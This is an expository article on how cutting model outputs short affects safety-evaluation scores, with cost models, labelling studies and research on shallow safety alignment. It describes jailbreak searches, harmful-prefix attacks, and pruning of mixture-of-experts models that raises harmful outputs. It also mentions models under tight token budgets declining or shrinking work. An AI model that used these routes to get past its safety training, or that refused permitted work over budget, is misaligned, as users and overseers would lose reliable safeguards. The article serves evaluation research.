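# Truncated and full-output scoring in language model safety evaluation

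## What is cut and what is scored

A safety evaluation gives a language model a set of test prompts, many of which it should refuse, and counts how often the output is harmful. Long outputs cost more to generate and to judge, so many evaluators stop the model early or judge only the opening of its output. A truncated score is a safety verdict on this first part. A full-output score covers everything the model produces until it ends its turn or, for an agent (a model that acts through software tools), its run. The two scores often agree. When they differ, the truncated score has either missed harm that came later or counted an answer as harmful that turned out to be harmless.

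Suppose a user asks for five customer reviews of a kettle that the user has never owned, to post under five different names. An invented response might read:

> I'd be careful with this. Reviews by people who have never used the product mislead shoppers, most shopping sites ban them, and many countries outlaw them. A seller who is caught can lose the account. Honest reviews are also easier to get than people think. Buyers respond well to a short note a week or two after delivery, and a few detailed reviews help sales more than a page of vague praise. Shoppers look for particulars, such as how long the kettle takes to boil, how loud it is, and whether the lid sticks. They tend to distrust reviews that all appear on the same day or repeat the wording of the product page. A clear refund policy on the box helps too. Here are five reviews you could post: "Bought this for my daughter's first flat.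 It boils two mugs in no time and the lid never sticks." "Third kettle in four years and the first I'd buy again" . . .

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The opening paragraph of this response ends near token 50, and the advice on honest reviews ends near token 150. With all five reviews, the response might run to 400 tokens.

The verdict on a response can depend on where the response is cut, even when the prompt, the model and the standard of judgment stay the same. For example, a response to a request for fake reviews may look like a refusal after 50 tokens and like sensible advice after 150, and be judged "safe" at both points. If the model has written the fake reviews by the end, the full response is judged "harmful". The criteria in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, support all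 three verdicts, because text that only discusses the requested behaviour does not count as harmful, and a caveat does not cancel a harmful answer that comes with it.

### Judges, refusals and the rate

A judge labels an output safe or harmful, and can be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. The simplest rules search for stock refusal phrases. The Center for AI Safety's *HarmBench Llama 2 13b cls* is a language model fine-tuned as a judge. It receives a description of a harmful behaviour and a "generation", and answers yes or no to whether the generation is an instance of that behaviour. The only output text it receives is what the evaluator passes in as the generation.

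Judges differ a good deal in quality. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024), a benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), compared six judges with the majority label of three experts on 300 examples. A phrase-matching rule agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, while the language model Llama-3-70B, with a suitable prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time.

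Refusal and harm are separate verdicts. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, for instance, used a refusal judge instructed to score only whether the model had answered, regardless of harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts responses into refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherent text. A model that agrees to write malware but produces only platitudes has neither refused nor done harm. The kettle response complies after a disclaimer, a pattern common enough that *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) lists "disclaimer" as one of five types of compliance.

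The harmful-response rate is the share of test prompts whose output the judge labels harmful. When the prompts are adversarial, researchers call it the attack success rate, or ASR. *SafeStart* (2026), to take a recent case, reports the share of 472 requests whose responses the classifier Llama Guard 3 8B labels harmful. Mazeika and colleagues write the rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

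The model $f$ writes $T$ tokens in reply to each of the test prompts $x_1$ to $x_N$. The judge $c$ marks each reply 1 if it shows the harmful behaviour $y$ and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average of these marks.

The output length $T$ is part of the definition of attack success rate (ASR). Rates measured at 150 and 512 tokens are different quantities, even when both are labelled "ASR", and Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of length can change the result considerably. Chao and colleagues, however, define a successful jailbreak through a judge applied to the model's output, with no length in the formula, and 150 tokens appears only in their software's default settings. HarmBench fixes $T$ at 512.

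The same $T$ can allow different amounts of text, because models divide text into tokens differently. The forum user wufanyou, in *Regarding to maxiumn number tokens of response for llama 3*, raised this with the organisers of a competition whose code cut responses with Llama 2's tokenizer. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, compared with Llama 2's 32,000, and the same text can take fewer tokens in Llama 3. Evaluations that set a limit in tokens should therefore specify the tokenizer.

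Truncation error is the truncated rate minus the full-output rate, for the same outputs and the same judge:

$$\Delta_T = \mathrm{ASR}_T - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{full}}$$

Late harm, meaning harmful content that first appears after the cut, pushes $\Delta_T$ below zero. Late recovery, in which the output begins by complying but later refuses or turns out to contain nothing harmful, pushes it above zero. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that a model may still go on to give a safe response even when an attack can force it to produce a complete affirmative opening.

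The two effects can offset each other. For example, 60 of 200 prompts might produce a harmful full output, a rate of 30%. If a short window misses 14 of these and wrongly counts 4 recoveries as harmful, the truncated rate is 50 in 200, or 25%. The rate is off by five percentage points, but 18 individual verdicts are wrong.

### Four kinds of cut

The most extreme form of truncation leaves no generated text to score. Before a model writes its first token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some researchers estimate refusal directly from those probabilities. *Steering to Say No* (2026) computes a refusal score at this step, the log-odds of refusal-related tokens such as "Sorry" and "I" against all others. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, suggests why this can work. Its example model gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful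 requests, while on harmless ones the most likely first token, "Here", reached only 0.26. The method is attractive because it takes less compute, since, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out, it doesn't need a full response.

A truncated score is a guess about text that the model has not generated. In sample refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traces, "sorry" is the third token and "cannot" or its equivalent is the seventh, so a measurement at the first token scores only the pronoun "I". The kettle response also begins with "I". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* checked a slightly longer proxy, the probability of "I can't", against labels on complete outputs. The proxy accounted for about 88% of refusals. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random refusal above a random compliant answer, was 0.764, while guessing would give 0.5.

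Work on multiple-choice tests had already shown that a model's first-token probabilities can point to a different answer from the one it writes. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored Llama2-7b-Chat on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 34.9% by the first token and 43.1% by the written answer. For a Mistral model, the two scores were nearly equal, at 53.2% and 53.6%. Most safety evaluation questions concern sensitive topics, where refusal is likely, and *My Answer is C* (2024) singles out such questions as ones where first-token results are especially doubtful.

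A generation limit stops the model itself, so the rest of the output is never produced, and the evaluator has to run the model again to learn what the limit removed. Models that write out their reasoning first may reach the limit before they start the answer. A good log records why each output ended. For example, the interface described in Anthropic's *Task budgets* returns one stop reason when the model ends its turn and another when the reply hits the limit. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of financial questions, had no finish reasons in its original data, so the researchers could not measure how often the limit had cut an answer and reran models to find out. Their software had also saved only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters of each answer, depending on the script, and a higher generation limit does not prevent this kind of cut in the log.

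Sometimes the full output exists but the judge or human labeller receives only part of it, called the scoring window. When a response exceeds the judge model's maximum input length, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* keeps the first tokens and flags the row, so readers can count the affected cases. Truncation at this stage is the easiest to undo, because the full text is saved and only has to be judged again. Beyer and colleagues find that some papers fix the number of tokens the model generates and others fix the number the judge reads. They argue instead for judging the full response, up to the end of the turn, because that is closest to how people use chat models.

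Human labellers can also work from excerpts, which is easy to overlook because their labels usually serve as the ground truth for checking automatic judges. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026), which reused JailbreakBench's set for comparing judges, notes that the responses in that set stop at 150 tokens. If the three experts labelled those same texts, Llama-3-70B's 90.7% measures agreement on the openings of responses, not accuracy on complete outputs.

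The later researchers used another judge to check whether responses had any substance. Because of the cut, they also had to rewrite its prompt to explain that stopping mid-sentence is not a defect, but that "Sure, here is a tutorial" with nothing after it is invalid.

### Clipping and capping

An evaluator can get the first 150 tokens by clipping, which means cutting a saved output afterwards, or by capping, which means generating with a limit of 150. For a left-to-right model under fixed decoding, both methods give the same text. Such a model generates each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so the prompt and earlier tokens determine each choice. The limit only determines when generation stops, so the first token is the same under a limit of 150 as under a limit of 5,000. If the first $k$ tokens are the same, token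 $k+1$ is too, so the outputs match up to the cut. With random sampling, they also match as long as the program uses the same seed and draws its random numbers in the same order.

*Beyond Truncation* (2026) tests an add-on that makes models finish sooner by changing only the scores of the tokens that end an answer. In its final test, all 192 first-turn answers, from three models, were token-for-token prefixes of the answers the models gave without the add-on. An audit of 4,724 decoding steps on one of the models found that the add-on changed eight decisions, in each case making the model stop.

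The equality holds only for a single reply. In a longer conversation, a capped first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second, so later replies can differ. Servers also add some noise because they process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Two greedy runs of the same prompt may therefore not match. Clipping one saved output avoids this problem.

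The first step of the argument does not hold for diffusion language models. These models start from a block of blank or noisy positions and fill it in over several rounds, working on many positions at once, so early words can depend on later ones. If the limit sets the size of the block, a smaller limit gives the model a smaller block to fill, which may change the opening words.

A model that knows its token limit can also change its response from the first word. Anthropic's task budgets, a beta feature for agents, give the model a running countdown of the tokens it has left, and the model paces its work to fit. The ordinary `max_tokens` limit just cuts the reply off and, according to the tutorial site All Things How, is invisible to the model. Anthropic warns that a budget far too small for the task can produce "refusal-like behavior", in which the model declines the work, shrinks it or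 stops early. This would be a serious problem in a safety evaluation, because an agent that declined a harmful job for lack of tokens would look like one that declined because of the harm. An instruction to answer in under 100 words raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Diagnostic and headline results

How much truncation matters depends on how the result is used. A diagnostic result helps someone debug, screen or explain, while a headline result is the basis for a paper, a model report or a release decision. First-token scores can be good diagnostics. For example, *Steering to Say No* uses its refusal score to detect small shifts in the tendency to refuse that a yes-or-no refusal rate would hide. *ClinTraceBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over clinical records, treats the share of answers that reach the token limit as a diagnostic. On one task, in the worst configuration,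 a 120-token limit cut off 86 to 88% of the answers from two models.

Checking for cut outputs can cast doubt on a study's main result. *CleanScore* (2026) audits whether models score better on a benchmark's public questions than on fresh ones. One small model hit the 320-token limit on 40.7% of the mathematics items. When the researchers excluded every question with a cut answer, one estimate changed from +0.015 to −0.008, and they concluded that only a rerun could settle it. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of refusals in medical conversations, includes cut outputs in its main analysis, then repeats the analysis without them and reports any change in the headline estimates or model rankings.

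An evaluator who keeps a cut output relies on its opening, and one who drops it removes long answers, which may well differ from short ones. Neither policy recovers the missing text. Anyone who runs a safety evaluation, or has to decide whether to believe one, needs to know when a verdict on the first $T$ tokens can replace a verdict on the full output as a headline result, and what is practical to do when it cannot.

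## Counting the cost of generation, judging and labelling

Truncation saves more money when people label the outputs than when an automatic judge scores them. At current prices, shorter outputs save a few dollars per thousand prompts with an automatic judge, but can save hundreds with three human labellers on each output.

The cost of one test prompt has three parts, for generating the output, judging it and paying people to label it:

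$$C = \underbrace{a_{\text{in}}P + a_{\text{out}}\min(L,T)}_{\text{generation}} + \underbrace{b_{\text{in}}\big(R+\min(L,T)\big) + b_{\text{out}}V}_{\text{judging}} + \underbrace{\frac{q\,k\,w\,h}{u}}_{\text{labelling}}$$

The prompt has $P$ tokens, the full output would have $L$, and the generation limit is $T$, so the model writes $\min(L,T)$ tokens. The tested model costs $a_{\text{in}}$ per token read and $a_{\text{out}}$ per token written, and the judge costs $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$. The judge reads the output and $R$ tokens of instructions and context, then writes a verdict of $V$ tokens. People label a share $q$ of the outputs, with $k$ labellers per output, each spending $h$ hours per label at an hourly wage $w$. Dividing by $u$, the share of labels that are usable, accounts for labels that the evaluator pays for but discards.

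Output tokens cost more than input tokens. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at \$4 per million input tokens and \$20 per million output tokens, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 at \$0.10 and \$0.50. On 27 September 2026, OpenAI charged \$10 and \$50 for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, and \$0.10 and \$0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. For all four models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. An automatic judge processes mostly input tokens, so judging a response usually costs less than generating it.

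### A worked example

Suppose 70% of responses are refusals of 60 tokens and 30% are answers of 1,200 tokens. The mean output is then

$$0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times \min(1200,\,T)$$

which gives 402 tokens in full, 196 with a 512-token limit and 87 with a 150-token limit. Full output therefore costs about 4.6 times as much in output tokens as the 150-token run. The long answers alone would suggest 8 times (1,200 against 150), but the refusals cost the same under every limit.

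The table adds the other automatic costs for 1,000 prompts, with Opus 5.5 as the tested model and Haiku 5.5 as the judge. It assumes 100-token prompts, 400 tokens of judge instructions and 20-token verdicts.

| Generation limit | Mean output (tokens) | Generation | Judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 402 | \$8.44 | \$0.09 | \$8.53 |
| 512 | 196 | \$4.31 | \$0.07 | \$4.38 |
| 150 | 87 | \$2.14 | \$0.06 | \$2.20 |

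The ratio between the first and last totals is only 3.9, because the prompt and the judge's instructions cost the same at every limit. A more expensive judge lowers the ratio further. If Opus 5.5 also does the judging, the full run costs \$12.05 and the 150-token run \$4.49, a ratio of 2.7.

Anthropic halves its input and output prices for batch processing, in which it returns results later. At that rate the full run costs \$4.27, slightly less than the 512-token run at the standard price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same discount. Evaluations seldom need answers within seconds, so batch processing is often an easier way to save money than truncating outputs, and it keeps the full outputs available for scoring.

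Truncating a stored output before an automatic judge reads it saves almost no money, because the evaluator has already paid to generate the full output. In the example, a 150-token scoring window saves about 3 cents per 1,000 outputs with Haiku 5.5 as the judge and \$1.26 with Opus 5.5.

The savings from truncation depend as much on the mix of responses as on the limit. Full output generates only 1.8 times as many tokens as a 150-token limit for a model that refuses 95% of the prompts, but 7.7 times as many for a model that refuses 10%. Refusals of 60 tokens fit within either limit, so all the savings come from longer responses, which are also where late harm and late recovery occur.

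Evaluators who run models on their own hardware may see a different ratio. Some software handles prompts in fixed groups and waits for the longest response in each group. Most groups will then take 1,200 steps, and a 150-token limit can cut the running time by a factor of nearly eight. With software that starts a new prompt whenever a response finishes, the ratio will be closer to 4.6.

The case for truncating generation is strongest in large sweeps. Beyer and colleagues compared two judges on 5,269,564 outputs. At the example's output lengths and Opus 5.5's standard price, a 150-token limit would save about \$33,000 in output tokens on a study of that size, compared with about \$3 on a benchmark of 500 prompts.

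### When a search comes first

Many adversarial evaluations search for a prompt that gets past the model's safety training before they score anything. The search can take far more compute than generating the output it leads to. Beyer and colleagues give rough counts in forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one token in ordinary generation. One automated search needs up to 60 generations from the tested model and 60 from a second model. At 500 tokens per generation, that is up to 60,000 forward passes for each test prompt, plus the judging.

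Cutting the final scored output from 500 tokens to 150 saves 350 of these passes, or about 0.6%. Letting it run to 1,200 tokens adds 700 passes, a little over 1%. Because these differences are small compared with the search, an evaluator who has already run the search has little reason to truncate the output.

If the tested model writes 150 tokens instead of 500 in each of its 60 attempts during the search, the count falls by 21,000 passes, or 35%, and the judge has less to read each time. But a judge that sees only openings will steer the search towards prompts that produce a compliant opening, even if the model then recovers. Scoring the final outputs in full corrects the reported rate for the prompts the search chose, but it won't find better prompts that the search passed over.

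Some prompt searches generate no output until they finish, so truncation saves little. One that Beyer and colleagues count uses 256,000 forward passes per prompt and then generates a single output. Cutting that output to 150 tokens saves about 0.1% of the passes. Beyer and colleagues offer these counts only to show the scale, since a pass over a whole candidate prompt can take more compute than a pass that adds one token.

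### Paying people to read

Human labels cost more than any of the automatic steps in the example. Annotators for *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, earned \$12 an hour, and those for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages, earned \$18. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, reports that its validity checks took an average of about 2.5 minutes for a single exchange and 6 minutes for a longer conversation. At \$12 an hour and 2.5 minutes each, a label costs 50 cents. Three labels on each of 1,000 outputs cost \$1,500, about 175 times the \$8.53 it costs to generate and judge the same outputs in full.

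How long a person takes to label a response depends on what they have to decide. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, six of the researchers labelled responses as either "refusal" or "compliance". Each labelled about 584 responses in 2 hours in the first round (12 seconds per response) and the same number in 5 hours in the second (31 seconds per response). Deciding whether a set of instructions would really help someone do harm takes longer, and may require a chemist or a security engineer.

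Discarded labels also raise the price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret "they", crowdworkers cost \$40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers kept only some workers' labels but had to pay everyone, so 100 usable examples cost \$93.33, making $u$ about 0.44. Local students cost more per 100 examples, at \$68.75, but less per usable label.

Truncating outputs saves far more on human labelling than on generation and automatic judging. At 240 words a minute, a labeller needs about 75 seconds to read the average full output in the example and about 16 seconds to read the average output capped at 150 tokens. With three labellers at \$12 an hour, the cap saves about \$590 per 1,000 outputs, compared with \$6.33 for generation and automatic judging. An evaluator who can afford to generate and automatically judge full outputs may therefore still have a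 strong financial reason to give labellers excerpts.

Researchers usually limit labelling costs by labelling fewer outputs. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, cites labour costs as the reason for labelling only 1,000 posts by hand, about 1% of its data. Human labels cost far more than model labels even for very short texts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a label from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent.

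Adding more labellers per output will not settle every case. *BabelSafe* had ten annotators judge each item, and 81.6% of their individual judgments matched the dataset's labels. For responses, the majority judgment matched the label 82.7% of the time. *BabelSafe* used responses written to be close to the line between safe and unsafe, so ordinary outputs should be easier to label.

### Labelling part of a response

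Research on summaries offers the best-known evidence that people can get nearly the same score by labelling only part of a long text. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% had no human evaluation of long model-written summaries. They then hired freelancers at \$15 to \$20 an hour to check 120 summaries, averaging just over 200 words, for statements the source document did not support.

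Annotators who gave one rating to a whole summary disagreed, with an average standard deviation of 14.0 on a 100-point scale. When annotators instead marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the researchers averaged the marks, the figure fell to 7.8. Marking every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues used the finished annotations to test what would have happened if each annotator had marked only a random share of the clauses.

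When annotators marked only half the clauses, the scores ranked summaries much as complete annotation did, with a Kendall's $\tau$ between 0.78 and 0.89 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). But the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30 to 40%. On biomedical summaries, marking 30% of the clauses or fewer gave noisier scores than a single rating of the whole text.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on answers to patients' questions. Six physicians, paid \$25 an hour, rated 300 answers by doctors, GPT-4 and a Llama model, with three physicians rating each answer. They rated either the whole answer or up to six randomly chosen sentences from it. Scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from six and cost about half as much.

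Rating three sentences instead of six halves the work, but it saves little or no time over rating the whole answer. A whole answer took 239 seconds to rate on average and six sentences took 460, so three would take roughly as long as the whole answer. At \$25 an hour, a whole-answer rating cost about \$1.66 per physician. The answers were also short, with mean lengths from 106 to 170 tokens, so many of these "multi-paragraph" answers would have fitted inside a 150-token window.

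When physicians rated single sentences instead of whole answers, their agreement on medical correctness rose from 0.74 to about 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. Agreement on whether an answer disclosed risks was low under both methods, and Bologna and colleagues suggest that this is because raters have to notice what an answer leaves out. Whole-answer ratings also had a flaw in how they scored correctness. Physicians rated the doctors' shorter answers well below the models' (0.78 against 0.92 and 0.93), but the gap disappeared when they rated single sentences.

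Neither study supports showing safety labellers only the opening. Both drew their clauses or sentences at random from the whole text, and the physicians could see the rest of the answer as well as the highlighted sentence. A summary's score is also an average over its clauses, which half of them can estimate fairly, whereas a response is harmful if any part of it is, so labelling only some of it can miss the harm.

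Take a response of ten passages with harmful content in one. A labeller who reads five at random misses it half the time. If three of the ten are harmful, the chance of missing all three is

$$\binom{7}{5}\Big/\binom{10}{5} = \frac{21}{252} \approx 8\%$$

A labeller who reads only the first five passages misses every response in which the harm starts later. The summaries Krishna and colleagues studied had many errors, and they warn that partial annotation may do badly on texts with very few.

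Newer safety work does label partial responses, but to train filters that check a response as a model writes it. *SentGuard* (2026) built 62,000 full and partial conversations by cutting responses at sentence boundaries, with extra cuts around the first sentence where unsafe content appears. Its labels are "safe", "uncertain" and "unsafe", and "uncertain" would suit human labellers working from excerpts. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) labels individual tokens by an automatic rule that marks the content words of harmful responses and skips words such as "the" and "of". Such labels can help train a filter to locate harmful content, but they don't measure how often a person with an excerpt would reach the same verdict as a person with the full response.

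### Spending a fixed budget

Money saved on length can buy more prompts, more samples per prompt, more judges or more labels. With $N$ prompts, $M$ samples of each and a budget of $B = NM$ outputs, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{NM} = \frac{M\,V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}{B}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much prompts differ from one another and $V_{\text{within}}$ how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ. For a fixed $B$ the variance is lowest at $M = 1$, so new prompts beat repeats. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same result for a related estimate, on the assumption that new, independent prompts are available and cost nothing.

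Safety evaluators often can't meet that assumption. Beyer and colleagues find that the common datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, many of which repeat the same structure. Near-copies add little precision. For mathematics questions generated from templates, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) found that going from 5 to 10 questions per template lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%.

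Repeated samples are worth paying for when the question is about an individual prompt, for example whether a model that refuses once will refuse every time. Beyer and colleagues note that sampling enough responses to an unchanged prompt can break even frontier models. Estimating a model's behavior on each prompt takes many outputs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested a method that chooses which prompt to sample next. On JailbreakBench, after generating as many outputs as there were prompts, the method had tried only 26% of the prompts. It needed four times as many outputs to reach all of them.

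The budget may be better spent on a second judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models score 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Repeated calls with the same settings accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing projects that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

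Using different judges helps more than running the same ones again. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which doesn't concern safety, found that repeat runs of a fixed panel of three judges did little, and it recommends spending on new responses instead.

The evidence is split on whether a fixed number of human ratings should go to more items or to more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of $n$ documents ranked systems more stably than two ratings on each of $n/2$. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated much larger pools of raters and found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison more reproducible than spreading the same total over more items. The case for repeated ratings is stronger when people disagree more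 about the same item, as they do about borderline harm.

Longer outputs differ from all of these purchases because they remove a bias, while the others reduce random error. In the worked example, \$8.53 buys 1,000 prompts in full or about 3,880 prompts at 150 tokens. If the harmful-response rate is near 30%, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points for the full run and 0.74 for the truncated one. Truncation error comes on top of the 0.74, and the two runs have the same expected squared error when

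$$|\Delta_T| = \sqrt{1.45^2 - 0.74^2} \approx 1.25 \text{ percentage points}$$

A truncation error above that threshold makes the full run more accurate, even with about a quarter of the prompts. The threshold falls as the budget grows, from about 4 points for a budget of 100 full outputs to 0.4 for 10,000. Messing shows the same effect for judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. With 2,000 matches, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt wording contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around a biased figure.

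The comparison also favors truncation because it assumes that the evaluator has 3,880 independent prompts to spend the savings on. For an evaluator with a fixed set of 500 prompts, the 150-token limit saves about \$3.17 in generation and judging but adds whatever error truncation causes.

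## Why the opening of a response often predicts the verdict, and when it fails

A model that refuses usually does so in its first sentence, and a model that begins a harmful answer usually finishes it. Scoring only the opening therefore often gives the same verdict as scoring the full output. Safety training produces this pattern, so its strength varies between models, and it fails on some prompts.

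Stock phrases make refusals easy to spot early. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. One Llama refusal was 325 tokens long, so a 150-token window would drop more than half of it without changing the verdict.

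### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, meaning the same network before its developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse. They first had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. At each position in each answer, they gave both models the instruction and the answer so far, and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

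$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<k}$ is the answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. The following examples treat all tokens except the one named as a single alternative. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 as the first token and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.65. If the chat model later gives the most likely next token a probability of 0.80 and the base model gives it 0.75, the divergence is about 0.007.

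For both Llama and Gemma, the chat model diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this "shallow safety alignment".

They then tested how much the opening matters by supplying it themselves. With no supplied opening, the base Llama model gave harmful outputs for 68.6% of the instructions. When its response had to start with "I apologize", the rate fell to 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. For the base Gemma model, the three rates were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. These models had no safety training, but they could have learned from ordinary writing that text that starts with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. When the researchers instead gave the chat models the first tokens of a harmful answer, the attack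 success rate climbed from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer.

Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to both main stages of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates human-written responses, and people don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses. Once it opens almost every response to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful continuation for training to penalise.

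The divergence figures are limited evidence about safety. Chat models also differ from their base models in tone and format, which may account for part of the early gap, and all the models were small ones from 2024 or earlier. The experiment with supplied openings is stronger evidence because it changed only the opening and measured harm in what followed. It also showed that scorers cannot rely equally on the same opening in every model. After "I apologize", the chat versions of both models produced no harmful outputs, while the base versions produced them about 14% of the time.

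### How much depends on the first token

*SafeStart* provides more recent evidence from mixture-of-experts models. These models pass each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and an operator can speed them up by running fewer experts. The researchers call this "truncation", but it removes experts rather than cutting the output text.

Cutting Qwen1.5-MoE from four experts per token to three raised its harmful-response rate from 46.6% to 65.0% under a prompt that told it not to refuse. Of the 472 responses, 101 changed from safe to harmful and 14 changed the other way. In 92 of the 101, the three-expert response differed from the four-expert one at the first token, and in 96 it differed within the first eight. Pairs of responses with the same verdict diverged later, at a median of 10 tokens, and two runs of the unmodified model diverged at a median of 36.

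To test whether the first token caused the harm, the researchers ran fewer experts only while the model processed the prompt and produced its first token, then switched to the original model for the rest. This reproduced 91% of the increase in harmful responses on Qwen1.5-MoE, 62% on OLMoE, and about half on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though the DeepSeek result was not statistically significant. When they instead ran all the experts for the prompt and first token and fewer afterwards, the increase was at most 0.9 percentage points on all three models.

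Much of the effect was present before the model wrote anything. The researchers measured the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt and calculated the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. Running fewer experts shifted the activations towards those for harmless requests. Reversing that shift removed 97% of the first-token increase on Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% on OLMoE.

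The results are less consistent on other models and prompts. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, only 41 of the 63 responses that turned harmful differed at the first token, although 57 differed within the first eight tokens. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which the researchers had held back as a check, the first token accounted for none of the increase.

When prompts dictate the opening words, responses diverge later, at a median of 29 tokens for the Qwen responses that turned harmful. On Ling-lite, another model, running fewer experts throughout raised the harmful-response rate by 6.8 points. Running all the experts for the first eight tokens and fewer afterward led to a larger increase of 12.5 points, but extending the full set to 32 tokens reduced the increase to 1.5 points. If a prompt fixes the opening words, scoring only those words measures whether the model followed the prompt's wording and gives little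 information about what it will write next.

The judges in these experiments read responses that stopped at 512 tokens for most of the models, including all those named here. Their verdicts are therefore truncated scores too, and exclude any harm that would have begun later.

### First-token refusal scores

Because so much can depend on the first token, the refusal scores described earlier can be useful without any generated text. If the model gives refusal-related tokens a total probability of $p$, the score is

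$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A total of 0.95 gives a score of about 2.9 and a total of 0.80 gives about 1.4, although greedy decoding may produce the same refusal in both cases. The score takes one forward pass per prompt, compared with about 400 for the average full output in the earlier compute example.

This makes the score useful for searching and selecting. An evaluator can use it to rank thousands of prompts or compare many versions of a model, then generate full outputs for the few that matter. *SafeStart* took a similar approach with a different early signal. It used the position at which responses diverged, together with trial runs, to choose how many opening tokens should get all the experts. Its reported rates came from judged responses, including responses to 889 requests that were not used to make that choice.

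Testing on the extra requests showed that the original prompts overstated the benefit of using all the experts for only the first token. Doing so removed the increase in harmful responses on the original prompts, but only 81% of the increase on the extra requests across three models. Using all the experts for the first eight tokens removed 90% of the increase on the extra requests.

First-token probabilities are an imperfect guide to the text that follows, as the earlier comparisons with written answers showed. Activations read before the response begins can have a similar limitation. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) compared activations from harmful and ordinary conversations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two groups overlapped immediately after the prompt but became easier to tell apart further into the response, provided the researchers inserted the marker that opens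 the assistant's turn and read the activations there. Simple classifiers trained on these readings were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out examples in several model families.

However, good detection did not always go with refusal. In a DeepSeek model, the classifier caught nearly all harmful continuations, but the model refused less reliably when it carried on writing after the same marker. A model can go on to write harmful text even when its activations distinguish that text from harmless text, so evaluators still have to check the text to know what users would receive.

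### When safety training reaches further

Developers can train a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did this by adding training examples that start with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. This training widened the gap between the aligned and unaligned models at later tokens.

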